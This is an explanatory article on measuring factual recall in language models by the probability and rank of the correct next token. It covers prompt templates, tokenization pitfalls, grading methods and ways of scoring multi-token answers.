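# Measuring factual recall in language models by the probability and rank of the correct token

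## Facts, prompts and next-token probabilities

Factual recall means that a language model supplies a fact from its own parameters (the numbers set by training), with no document or search engine to copy from. Researchers often measure it with an unfinished sentence. For example, they give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and look at how much probability it gives the correct next word, "Seattle", and how many other words it gives a higher probability. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, an influential early version of this test, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___".

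The measurement needs no special equipment because it uses the next-word probabilities that a language model already produces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. For example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" should get a high probability and "wasn't" a low one.

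### Tokens, logits and the softmax

"Word" is a simplification, because models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can read and produce. A common way to build that list is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the list reaches the size the developer wants. Common words end up as single tokens, while unusual strings stay in pieces. An example in Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, splits the misspelling "beeaaaach" into "bee", "aaa" and "ach".

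Vocabularies differ a lot in size. Among the models that Petroni and colleagues tested in 2019, BERT had about 30,000 tokens and ELMo about 800,000. An unsigned tutorial, *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, gives about 248,320 for Qwen3.5, a recent model.

Token boundaries affect the test. *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on tokenization, explains that GPT-2 and its descendants attach the space between two words to the second word, so "hello" and " hello" are different tokens. The correct continuation of the Space Needle prompt is therefore " Seattle", with its space, and the prompt has to stop right after the last letter of "downtown". A stray space at the end would make the model continue from a position that rarely occurs in ordinary text, which could lower the score for " Seattle" even if the model can recall the city. The target token is the token that a correct completion must begin with.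 Here it is the whole answer, though a longer or rarer name might need several tokens.

After processing the prompt, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, and divides each result by the sum of them all. In symbols, a token i with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

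$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of only four tokens and gave them the following (invented) logits after "The Space Needle is in downtown":

| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 5 | 148.41 | 0.839 |
| Portland | 3 | 20.09 | 0.114 |
| Tacoma | 2 | 7.39 | 0.042 |
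| and | 0 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The third column adds up to 176.89, and 148.41 divided by 176.89 is 0.839. (The rounded probabilities add up to 1.001; the exact ones add up to 1.)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits would change none of the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, Seattle's probability can fall even if its logit stays the same. If Portland's logit rose from 3 to 5, for example, Seattle's probability would drop from 0.839 to 0.486. Sorting the tokens by logit gives the same order as sorting them by probability.

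### From a fact to a prompt

To test facts in bulk, researchers first write each one as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The running example is (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the notation (s, r, o) for a triple, and its project page gives the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer).

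Researchers use templates to turn triples into text that a model trained on ordinary prose can continue. A template is a sentence pattern for one relation, with a slot for the subject. For "place of birth", Petroni and colleagues used "[S] was born in [O]". To make a prompt, the researcher fills in the subject's name and cuts the sentence off where the object would start. Since only the name changes, one template can produce a prompt for every person whose birthplace is recorded.

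One triple can also fit many templates. Meng and colleagues use both "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle is located in the city of". *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) also tests the Space Needle, using the template "{} is a landmark in the city of". The wording varies even more for musical instruments. A slide by Meng and colleagues uses "known as a master of the" for Niccolò Paganini and the violin, and "a virtuoso on the" for Jimi Hendrix and the guitar.

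The last words of a prompt strongly affect which continuations are plausible. "The Space Needle is in" could be followed by "Seattle", but also by "Washington", "the" or "need of repair". If the prompt ends with "in downtown", the next words will almost always be the name of a city. Hakimi and colleagues put "the city of" in their template for the same reason, since both "Paris" and "France" would correctly complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in".

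Petroni and colleagues tested only objects, though a prompt could leave out the subject or the relation instead. They pointed out that reversing a relation ("contains" for "contained by") turns the subject into an object, so subjects can still be tested. Relations are harder to test because most take several tokens to express and can be worded in many ways, and it's unclear which wording to mark as correct. Petroni and colleagues also kept only single-token objects, since scoring longer answers requires extra choices that could obscure the result.

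### Why the object usually comes last

Most current language models, including the GPT, Claude and Llama families, are left-to-right models (also called causal or autoregressive). They compute the probability of each token only from the tokens before it, so in a test of recall the subject and the relation must both come before the gap.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) includes the templates "The author of [X] is [Y]." and "[Y] wrote [X]." In the first, a left-to-right model has processed the book's title by the time it reaches the gap for the author's name. In the second, the gap comes before the title, so the model's distribution there is identical for *Life of Pi* and *The Hunger Games* and can't measure recall of either book's author.

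Such a template can still be used by writing out the complete sentence once for each possible author and comparing the probabilities of the whole sentences. Filling in candidates is also useful when the object comes last. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) scores "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" against versions with Berlin and three other wrong places, adjusts for the length of each candidate, and takes the highest scorer as the model's prediction. Choosing among five candidates is a different measurement from reading the distribution over every possible next token.

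BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, belongs to another family, the masked models. In training, some words in a passage are hidden and the model learns to restore them from the text on both sides, so the gap in a prompt can be anywhere. Petroni and colleagues gave BERT the prompt "Paul Toungui is a ___ by profession", for which the correct answer is "politician". The five highest-scoring tokens were lawyer, journalist, teacher, doctor and physician, which are all professions but all wrong. The words "by profession" after the gap probably helped BERT predict professions. A left-to-right model would have had only "Paul Toungui is a" to work from, and "former" or "French" would also be plausible next words there.

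The two families also differ in which position's output the researcher uses. In a left-to-right model, it is the last token before the gap. In BERT, a special mask token fills the gap, and the researcher uses the output at that token. Both models produce logits that go through a softmax, so the arithmetic above is the same.

### From probabilities to text

To produce text, a program repeatedly chooses a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The simplest rule for choosing is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the four-token example, it gives "Seattle" every time.

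Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and most applications instead sample the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the example, sampling would produce "Seattle" about 84 times in 100 and something false or ungrammatical the other 16. Developers often adjust the probabilities by dividing all the logits by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "Seattle" from 0.839 to 0.980, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.598, but neither would change the order of the four tokens. The natural choice for a test of recall is the unadjusted distribution (a temperature of 1), because at any other temperature the probabilities also reflect a setting that someone chose to improve the generated text.

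Reading the distribution directly also avoids the randomness of sampling. A single sampled answer is either right or wrong, but one run of the model gives the probability of the correct token, which is how often it would be sampled over many draws.

The model's stage of training also matters. Pretraining, the longest stage, teaches a network to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text and produces a base model. A base model given half a sentence will continue it. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, in which the model learns from many examples of requests with suitable responses, followed by training on people's preferences and on reasoning problems. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants.

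An instruction-tuned model still predicts tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:" to signal that an answer comes next. "Charles" should then be a very probable next token, and once the program has added it, "Darwin" should be too. But chat software normally wraps a user's message in other text, such as standing instructions to the assistant, and the next token may well begin a polite full sentence. An unfinished statement suits a base model much better, because it looks like the text the model was trained on.

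### The test

With these pieces in place, the test has three steps:

1. Write the prompt. Take a fact triple, put its subject into a template for its relation, and stop just before the object: "The Space Needle is in downtown".
2. Run the model once and read the distribution at the next position.
3. Find the target token, " Seattle", and record its probability and its rank, which is one plus the number of tokens with a higher score.

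The toy model gives the target token, Seattle, a probability of 0.839 and a rank of 1. If Portland had received the score of 5 and Seattle the score of 3, Seattle would have a probability of 0.114 and a rank of 2, and greedy decoding would have output Portland. Some papers report the logarithm of the probability, or its negative, the surprisal, which is small when the model gives the token a high probability. Using natural logarithms, the surprisals in the two cases are 0.18 and 2.18.

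Real vocabularies spread the probability over far more tokens than a toy example does, and the correct token's probability is often lower. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts for which greedy decoding with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, led to the correct object. The correct object's average probability was 27.0%.

The researcher needs access to the model's scores. With an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, anyone can run the network and read all of its logits. If a closed model's interface returns only text, the researcher can do no better than count correct answers over repeated samples.

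The test has two main uses. One is to compare how much different models know, or how much one model knows at different stages of training. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes to map knowledge across subject areas and model versions by comparing the surprisal of "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". Hakimi and colleagues tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B from across its training. The correct first token ranked top for 80% of the facts about places by about step 25,000, but it took until about step 70,000 to do so for 80% of the facts about people's names.

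The other use is to choose facts for studies of a model's internal mechanisms, or to check what the model can do before studying them. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) begins its study of internal representations by checking how often models predict the correct label. On one of its four datasets, Llama-3.1 does so 97% of the time and Gemma-2 only 59%. Meng and colleagues gathered their 1,000 prompts for causal tracing, a method for finding which internal states carry a recalled fact, which makes little sense if the model doesn't recall the fact.

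## What counts as a correct completion

If a model ranks " Seattle" first when asked to complete a sentence about the Space Needle's location, the completion is easy to mark as correct. It is harder to mark a different spelling of the right answer, another answer that is also true, or only the start of a long name, and studies differ in which of these they accept.

### Four tests

The strictest test is whether the model's top token is the target token. Petroni and colleagues used this test for their main score, giving a fact 1 if the recorded object ranked first and 0 otherwise.

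A looser test accepts any listed name of the right object. Strings that express the same answer, such as "US" and "United States", are its surface forms, and those listed in a database are its aliases. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), a set of fill-in-the-blank prompts in 23 languages, uses aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit. It counts an answer as correct if it matches any alias, ignoring capitalization.

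Meng and colleagues used a third test to pick their 1,000 prompts for causal tracing. They kept a fact if GPT-2 XL's greedy continuation named the correct object before any other capitalized word. "The city of Seattle, Washington" would pass, but "The Pacific Northwest city of Seattle" would fail because "Pacific" comes first. They then moved any words before the object into the prompt, so the prompt ended just before the object. This procedure guaranteed that the object's first token was GPT-2 XL's top choice on every prompt.

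The fourth test uses another language model, usually called a judge, to mark the response. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a study of wrong answers to factual questions, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The judge receives the question, the correct answer with its aliases, and the response. Its instructions are to accept a response that contains the correct answer or something functionally equivalent, and to ignore punctuation, capital letters and extra words. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict of true or false.

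### Five hard cases

Petroni and colleagues printed the top five tokens that BERT-large, the larger of their two BERT models, gave for a random selection of prompts. Five of these are awkward to mark (the numbers are log probabilities):

- "English bulldog is a subclass of ___". The recorded answer is "dog" (−2.4), but the top token was "dogs" (−0.3).
- "Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party". The recorded answer is "Labor" (−2.9), which came fifth. "Labour" (−1.3) came first.
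- "Pope Clement VII has the position of ___". The recorded answer is "pope" (−2.6), behind "cardinal" (−2.4) and "Pope" (−2.5).
- "Sodium sulfide consists of ___". The recorded answer is "sodium" (−2.5), behind "water" (−1.2) and "sulfur" (−1.7).
- "Dani Alves plays with ___". The recorded answer is "Barcelona", which didn't make the top five. "Santos" (−2.4) came first.

The exact-token test rejects all five. "Water" and "Santos" are wrong, and any sensible test would reject them too, but the tests disagree on near misses. The table below gives each test's result if the answer in the first column were the model's whole answer. The last row is a hypothetical answer naming the club Alves actually played for in 2018, the year Google released BERT.

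| Answer | Recorded answer | Exact token | Any alias | Object before other capitalized words | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | dog | Reject | Accept if the plural is listed | Accept if the code matches parts of words | Probably accept |
| Labour | Labor | Reject | Accept if that spelling is listed | Reject | Probably accept |
| Pope | pope | Reject | Accept | Accept if the code ignores capitals | Probably accept |
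| sulfur | sodium | Reject | Accept if the list covers every valid object | Reject | Accept if the list covers every valid object |
| Paris Saint-Germain | Barcelona | Reject | Reject, unless the list covers several dates | Reject | Probably reject |

"Dogs", "Pope" and "sulfur" should all count as correct. The exact-token test rejects all three. The alias test accepts them if its list is complete enough, and the judge should accept the first two without help.

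"Labour" is less clear. Scholes belonged to the Australian Labor Party, which spells its name without the "u". BERT's answer may refer to that party with the British spelling, or to the British party, as if Scholes were a British politician. Its second-ranked completion was "Conservative", which fits the British reading better. None of the four tests can distinguish these explanations, because they all use only the answer.

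The pope case shows that the order of operations matters. If a researcher takes BERT's top token and then checks it against a list of aliases, the answer is "cardinal" and it fails. But if the log probabilities are natural logarithms, "Pope" and "pope" have probabilities of about 0.082 and 0.074, which add up to 0.156, against 0.091 for "cardinal". Adding up the surface forms before ranking would therefore make "pope" the top answer. (Clement VII had also been a cardinal before he became pope, so "cardinal" isn't entirely wrong either.)

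The prompt about Alves's club doesn't specify a date. He left Barcelona, the recorded answer, in 2016 and was at Paris Saint-Germain in 2018, so a model with fully up-to-date knowledge in 2018 would have failed all four tests. The recorded answer became correct again briefly when he rejoined Barcelona in 2021. BERT's fourth choice, "Brazil", was true in another sense, since he played for the national team. A better grader can't fix this, so the researcher has to put a date in the prompt, accept every club he has played for, or drop the relation.

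The capitalized-word test was designed for names, so it works poorly for lowercase answers like "sodium". A model that continues the sodium sulfide prompt with "water, zinc, sulfur and sodium" would pass, because no capitalized word comes before "sodium".

### Facts with several right objects

Some prompts have several correct completions. Sodium sulfide consists of two elements, for example, and most countries have diplomatic relations with dozens of others. A test that accepts only one answer to such prompts will mark many correct answers wrong. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways.

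Petroni and colleagues tested one object at a time and removed the other recorded objects from the candidate set (the tokens among which the target is ranked). For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the recorded answer was Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India slightly higher. If the data also list India as a correct object, removing it moves Uganda to first place. In the sodium sulfide case, removing "sulfur" would only move "sodium" from third to second, because "water" would still rank higher.

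Jiang and colleagues accepted any valid object instead, so both France and Canada would count as correct for the United States. This rule is simple and doesn't penalize a model for recalling only one of the answers. But it makes some relations very easy, since a model that outputs "France" for every country will nearly always be right.

The most demanding approach is to ask the model for every correct answer. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, a set of questions about 234 Wikidata relations, put up to ten solved examples before each question to show the model how to separate several answers with semicolons. They computed precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave). For the languages Natalie Portman speaks, the dataset gives English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. If a model answers English, Spanish,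 French and Italian, three of its four answers are correct, so its precision is 75%. It has given three of the five correct languages, so its recall is 60%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 67%.

About 9% of the KAMEL test questions have more than one answer. The models' F1 was a little over 5% on questions with two answers and between 1% and 5% on those with more. These scores probably understate what the models could recall. As Kalo and Fichtel point out, the solved examples often contained only a single answer, so they gave little indication that a model should give several.

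### How good are alias lists?

Accepting aliases raises scores slightly. In KAMEL, each correct answer has 3.19 names on average. The best model, OPT-13b, scored an F1 of 17.62% when any of these names counted and 16.08% when only the main Wikidata name did. One reason for the difference is that models tend to write "USA" where the main name is "United States of America".

Jiang and colleagues checked more than 400 answers in English, Spanish and Greek that their alias test had rejected, and found that around 3% were correct. One was "the Federal Republic of Germany", which was missing from the list of names for Germany. Such gaps are to be expected, because Wikidata's editors add aliases mainly to make items easier to find in the site's search box. Delpeuch (2019), whose OpenTapioca system matches names in text to Wikidata entries, noted that "Trump" was an alias of Donald Trump but "Cameron"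 was not an alias of David Cameron.

Lists can also count wrong answers as correct, because different things share names. *Survey on English Entity Linking on Wikidata* (2021) found that about 3 million of the database's roughly 73 million distinct English names and aliases (4%) point to more than one item. When a name matched several items, *Prompting as Probing* (2022), an entry in a contest to build databases from language models, chose the one with the most recorded facts, assuming that a well-documented item was more likely to be the answer. That is a reasonable guess, but when the answer is an obscure person, it would pick a famous person with the same name instead.

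In multilingual tests, the choice of accepted names can reverse a result. Jiang and colleagues trained a multilingual BERT further in two ways, once on ordinary Greek sentences and once on text in which they had swapped some names between Greek and English. When only Greek answers counted, the model trained on ordinary text got more facts right, 11.5% against 9.3%. When English answers also counted, the model trained on mixed text did better, with 18.4% against 12.7%. It had often recalled the fact but named the answer in English. For example, it completed a Greek sentence about what category theory belongs to with the English word "mathematics".

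*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) reran a multilingual test, accepting every alias of the answer and the English names as correct. It did not inflect the aliases, to save computing time, so some would be ungrammatical in the sentence in languages with case endings. It also points out that nobody seems to have studied aliases of the subject, even though a model may well recall a fact about a person under one name and miss it under another.

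### How good are judge models?

A judge doesn't need a complete list of accepted answers, since it can recognize "the Federal Republic of Germany" as Germany. Sok and colleagues tested this on 200 answers from Llama-3.1 8B to questions in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. Half were ordinary answers, and for the other half they had supplied the first token. One author checked every label by hand, and the judge's verdicts matched the labels on 93% of the answers.

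Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were correct answers that the judge had rejected. Five gave only the year where the recorded answer was a full date, such as "1776" for 4 July 1776. Three gave the right answer and then added others. In two cases the judge wrongly required every alias to appear, so it rejected "Lonnie Donegan" because the response left out his birth name. Two worded the answer differently, such as "Fraternals" for "fraternal twins", and one gave a rounded number.

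So an answer this judge accepts is almost certainly correct, but the judge rejects some answers that a person would accept. Sok and colleagues estimate that it understates the accuracy of ordinary answers by about 6 points. The 93% agreement also depends on one person's judgment of which answers are correct. If "1776" is counted as wrong, agreement rises to 95.5%. The sample is small and covers only one model's answers.

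The choice of grader may matter less for comparing models or methods than these errors suggest. Sok and colleagues repeated their main comparison with plain string matching against the aliases, and the gains appeared again for every model and language. Unlike string matching on the next token, a judge grades finished text, so it gives a verdict on one answer but does not measure the probability that the model gave to the correct one.

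### Why early work allowed only one-token objects

Recall is easier to measure if the answer is a single token. Longer answers require extra settings, such as the number of partial answers to track, the correction for length and the penalty for repetition. Petroni and colleagues wanted to keep these settings from affecting the score.

Their focus on BERT made the problem worse. A left-to-right model can write a long answer one token at a time, but a masked model needs the number of gaps set in advance, and that number reveals the length of the answer. Jiang and colleagues tried every length from one to five tokens in English (up to ten in some other languages) and kept the answer with the highest model confidence. This method often selected the wrong length. When they supplied the right one, accuracy rose by an average of 75% in relative terms but stayed below 20%.

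The one-token rule excludes many facts. Jiang and colleagues found that more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata involve names of several tokens, including common ones such as "United States". The rule also excludes full personal names, full dates and most titles of books and films. Petroni and colleagues also required each object to be a single token in every model they compared, which left a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. Kalo and Fichtel note that because these are frequent words, the answers to questions about places tend to be countries and famous cities, and villages are left out.

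Testing only facts with one-token answers inflates models' scores, but it's hard to say by how much. On 40 relations that both sets of prompts cover, OPT-13b scored 52.9% on Petroni and colleagues' one-token facts and 24.0% on KAMEL, which includes longer answers. But KAMEL also has more obscure subjects and leaves out facts whose answer appears in the subject's name, so answer length explains only part of the gap.

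Jiang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, with one model and one set of English prompts. With their simplest method of generating answers, multilingual BERT got 22.4% of the one-token answers right and 5.6% of the longer ones. A more elaborate method raised the score on longer answers to 11.1% but cut the score on one-token answers to 9.3%. Because the model's parameters were the same both times, these changes suggest that the worry about extra settings was justified.

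### Scoring longer answers

With a left-to-right model, a researcher can score an answer of any length without generating text. They append the answer's $L$ tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_L$, to the prompt $c$, run the model once, and read the probability of each answer token given everything before it. There are three common ways to turn those probabilities into a score.

The simplest is to use only the first token, $p(t_1 \mid c)$. The second is to multiply the conditional probabilities together:

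$$P = p(t_1 \mid c) \times p(t_2 \mid c, t_1) \times \dots \times p(t_L \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{L-1})$$

The third is the length-normalized mean, which is the logarithm of that product divided by the number of tokens, $\frac{1}{L}\log P$. Exponentiating it gives $P^{1/L}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Take the prompt "Ernest Rutherford was born in", for which the correct answer is New Zealand. Suppose a model gives " New" a probability of 0.40 and " England" 0.20. After " New", it gives " York" 0.60 and " Zealand" 0.30. (These numbers are invented.) The three scores are then:

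| Answer | First token only | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.49 |
| England | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| New Zealand | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 0.35 |

The model passes if only the first token is scored, because " New" is the target token and has rank 1. Yet greedy decoding would produce "New York". Both answers start with the same token, so the model would get the same score even if " Zealand" had a probability of zero. New Zealand ranks third by the product of its token probabilities and second by the average per token.

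Different answers often share a first token. "Charles" begins both Charles Darwin and Charles Dickens, so a model that confuses the two would still pass a first-token test on who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Hakimi and colleagues measured OLMo-7B's progress on first tokens, some of which could have led to a wrong name.

A model can extend a correct one-token answer into a wrong one. Sok and colleagues gave 16 models the first token of the answer. Even when that token was the whole answer, the models' final responses were correct only 86% to 93% of the time. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, extended "Colorado" to "Colorado River" and "Cow" to "Cowpox". Counting the full stop or line break that should follow as part of the answer catches most such cases.

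The product has the clearest meaning of the three scores because it is the probability that sampling from the unadjusted distribution would produce exactly those tokens. However, every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long names tend to score lower than short ones.

Length normalization corrects for the bias against answers with more tokens, but it can easily overcorrect. Suppose a tokenizer splits a rare name into four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.10 and each of the others 0.99, because the first token nearly determines the rest. The product is 0.097, but the geometric mean per token is 0.56. The name therefore scores higher than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.50, even though the model is about five times as likely to write the one-token answer.

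In tests by Jiang and colleagues, length normalization lowered accuracy from 13.7% to 8.6% in English and from 6.6% to 4.0% in Chinese. Their model also determined the length of its answer, so the result may not apply to a fixed list of candidates, where some correction for length is easier to justify.

### Spaces and tokenizers

The same answer can be one token in one model and several in another. Kalo and Fichtel found that the one-token answers used by Petroni and colleagues averaged 2.87 tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer.

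Differences in tokenization affect the three scores differently. Suppose one model splits "New Zealand" into two tokens and another splits it into three, and both give the whole name a probability of 0.12. The products of their token probabilities are equal, but the geometric means per token are 0.35 and 0.49, so the second model appears to recall the fact better only because its tokenizer splits the name into more pieces. First-token scores are even less comparable, because the two models may be scored on different target tokens.

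The gap widens outside the Latin alphabet. Sok and colleagues found that, under the tokenizers of three model families, most correct answers in the non-Latin scripts they tested began with a single-character token. In Russian the first token is often one Cyrillic letter, which narrows down the answer very little, whereas one Chinese or Korean character narrows it down much more. A first-token score of 30% in Russian is therefore not comparable to the same score in English.

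Leading spaces also cause errors. With GPT-2, a program that looks up "Seattle" instead of " Seattle" will read the probability of a different token, or of a fragment such as "Se", and may wrongly report that the model failed to recall where the Space Needle is. BERT's tokenizer instead marks the pieces that continue a word and leaves the start of a word unmarked, so "Seattle" is correct there. In a chat format, the answer usually begins on a new line with no space before it, which also changes the target token.

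The safest procedure is to tokenize the prompt and answer together as one string, check that the prompt's tokens are the same as when it is tokenized alone, and treat the remaining tokens as the answer. The researcher should do this separately for every model. Listing the first token of every object in a relation also helps, because it shows which objects share a first token and therefore need a score that covers the whole name.

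## What the probability of the target token shows

The target probability is the probability that a model gives to the target token at the position where the object should appear. For a prompt $c$ and a target token $t$, it is $p(t \mid c)$, the softmax output for $t$. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that number, and the surprisal is the log-probability with its sign reversed:

$$S(t \mid c) = -\log p(t \mid c)$$

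A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 to the surprisal with natural logarithms, or exactly 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of 0.69 (1 bit), and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.91 (9.97 bits).

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average surprisal of the next token in the training text. The surprisal of " Seattle" after the Space Needle prompt is the same quantity measured at a single position where the next token depends on a fact.

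### What right-or-wrong scoring misses

Suppose a researcher tests a model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" at five stages of its training and gets these (invented) results:

| Stage | Probability of Seattle | Probability of Portland | Surprisal of Seattle | Is the top token correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.91 | No |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 2.30 | No |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.84 | No |
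| 4 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Yes |

Most of the learning happened before stage 3 and after stage 4, but the score in the last column changes only between those two stages, when the model's distribution barely changed. Stage 3 is a near miss, yet it gets the same score as stage 1. Stages 4 and 5 also get the same score, though sampling would produce "Seattle" about 45 times in 100 at stage 4 and 90 times in 100 at stage 5.

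Researchers who study how models learn facts use scores on individual tokens for this reason. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes training models on synthetic biographies, written so that predicting certain tokens requires knowledge of the person. Measuring performance on those tokens takes little compute and shows the model's factual knowledge at any point in training.

Probability can also reveal an experiment's effect when the model's answer never changes. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied a version of Qwen3 that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They added noise to the subject of each prompt, then restored the contribution of one expert. The probability of the correct token rose in 67.2% of the 128 test cases, but that token never became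 the model's top choice, so a count of correct answers would have shown no benefit.

### Where the rest of the probability goes

The target token can have a low probability because the model favors a wrong answer, or because the token competes with other continuations that are compatible with recalling the fact.

Some of the probability goes to tokens that are not answers. After "The Space Needle is in", a model might give " the" a probability of 0.50, because "the city of Seattle" and "the Pacific Northwest" are natural continuations. If it gives " Seattle" 0.06 and " Portland" 0.001, the target probability is low, but it is still 60 times the probability of the wrong city. Better templates reduce this problem but don't remove it, and even on Meng and colleagues' prompts the average target probability was only 27.0%.

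Other true answers also take probability away from the target token. KAMEL lists five languages that Natalie Portman speaks, so a model that had learned all five and divided its probability evenly among them would give each one 0.20. Further learning could not raise all five above 0.20 at once.

Finally, different names for the same answer split the probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model that can identify the right kind of object will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may get a higher score. In another example, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous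 nation in North America, but scored "Canada" higher once the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.".

Wording can greatly affect the probability. Holtzman and colleagues compared "it was 3 AM" with "it was 3:30AM" as reasons why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave them log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, making the first about 55 times as probable as the second. Scoring complete statements doesn't avoid the problem, as Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*.

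*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes measuring such effects directly by training models on the same knowledge in different wordings or languages and comparing their scores on a standard test. Since the models were given equivalent information, any gap must come from the measurement.

### Adding up the names of an answer

The obvious remedy is to add the probabilities of all acceptable names, as in the earlier example of "Pope" and "pope". The sum is how often sampling would produce any of them, provided that no name on the list is the beginning of another, since the longer name would then count twice.

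*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) instead takes the logarithm of the names' average probability. This prevents a list from raising the score merely by being long, but a thorough list can lower the score by including unlikely names. If "United States" has a probability of 0.30 and "USA" has 0.10, the sum is 0.40 and the average is 0.20. Adding "U.S. of A." with a probability near zero leaves the sum at 0.40 but cuts the average to 0.13, even though the model hasn't changed.

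*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) proposes a more general version of the sum. It writes the requirement for a good answer as a logical formula and computes the total probability of the outcomes that satisfy it. The score then depends on whether the formula covers every outcome that should count. Any method that adds the probabilities of different names has this weakness, and a missing name makes the model look less knowledgeable than it is.

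Careful prompts can also limit the competition. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* uses consistent formatting, leading spaces that match ordinary text, and checks with several response formats.

### Dividing by the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of names. It divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase:

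$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral phrase})}$$

They call the logarithm of this ratio domain conditional pointwise mutual information. For "The bar closed because", the neutral phrase is "because". For a factual prompt, it could be the template without its subject.

The correction is meant to cancel out the rarity of a name such as "whirlpool bath", which has a low probability after both the question and the neutral phrase. As an invented example, suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, and gives "puddle" 0.010 and 0.001. "Puddle" has the higher probability after the question. Dividing the first probability by the second gives "whirlpool bath" a score of 200 and "puddle" a score of 10, so the correction selects "whirlpool bath".

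Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. The method raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. It was the best method or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model's size.

It did worse than other methods on three of them, for a different reason each time:

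- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. Many of the wrong endings are odd in themselves, so it helps to know how probable an ending is on its own, and the correction discards this information. The largest GPT-3 scored 57.6% with plain probability and 53.5% with the correction. Averaging the log-probability per token did far better, at 77.2%.
- ARC Easy is a set of school science questions whose correct answers are often stock phrases. The correction penalizes phrases that are common anyway, and accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.
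- BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and they were too hard for nearly all the models. Ignoring the passage and choosing the generally more probable answer usually worked best.

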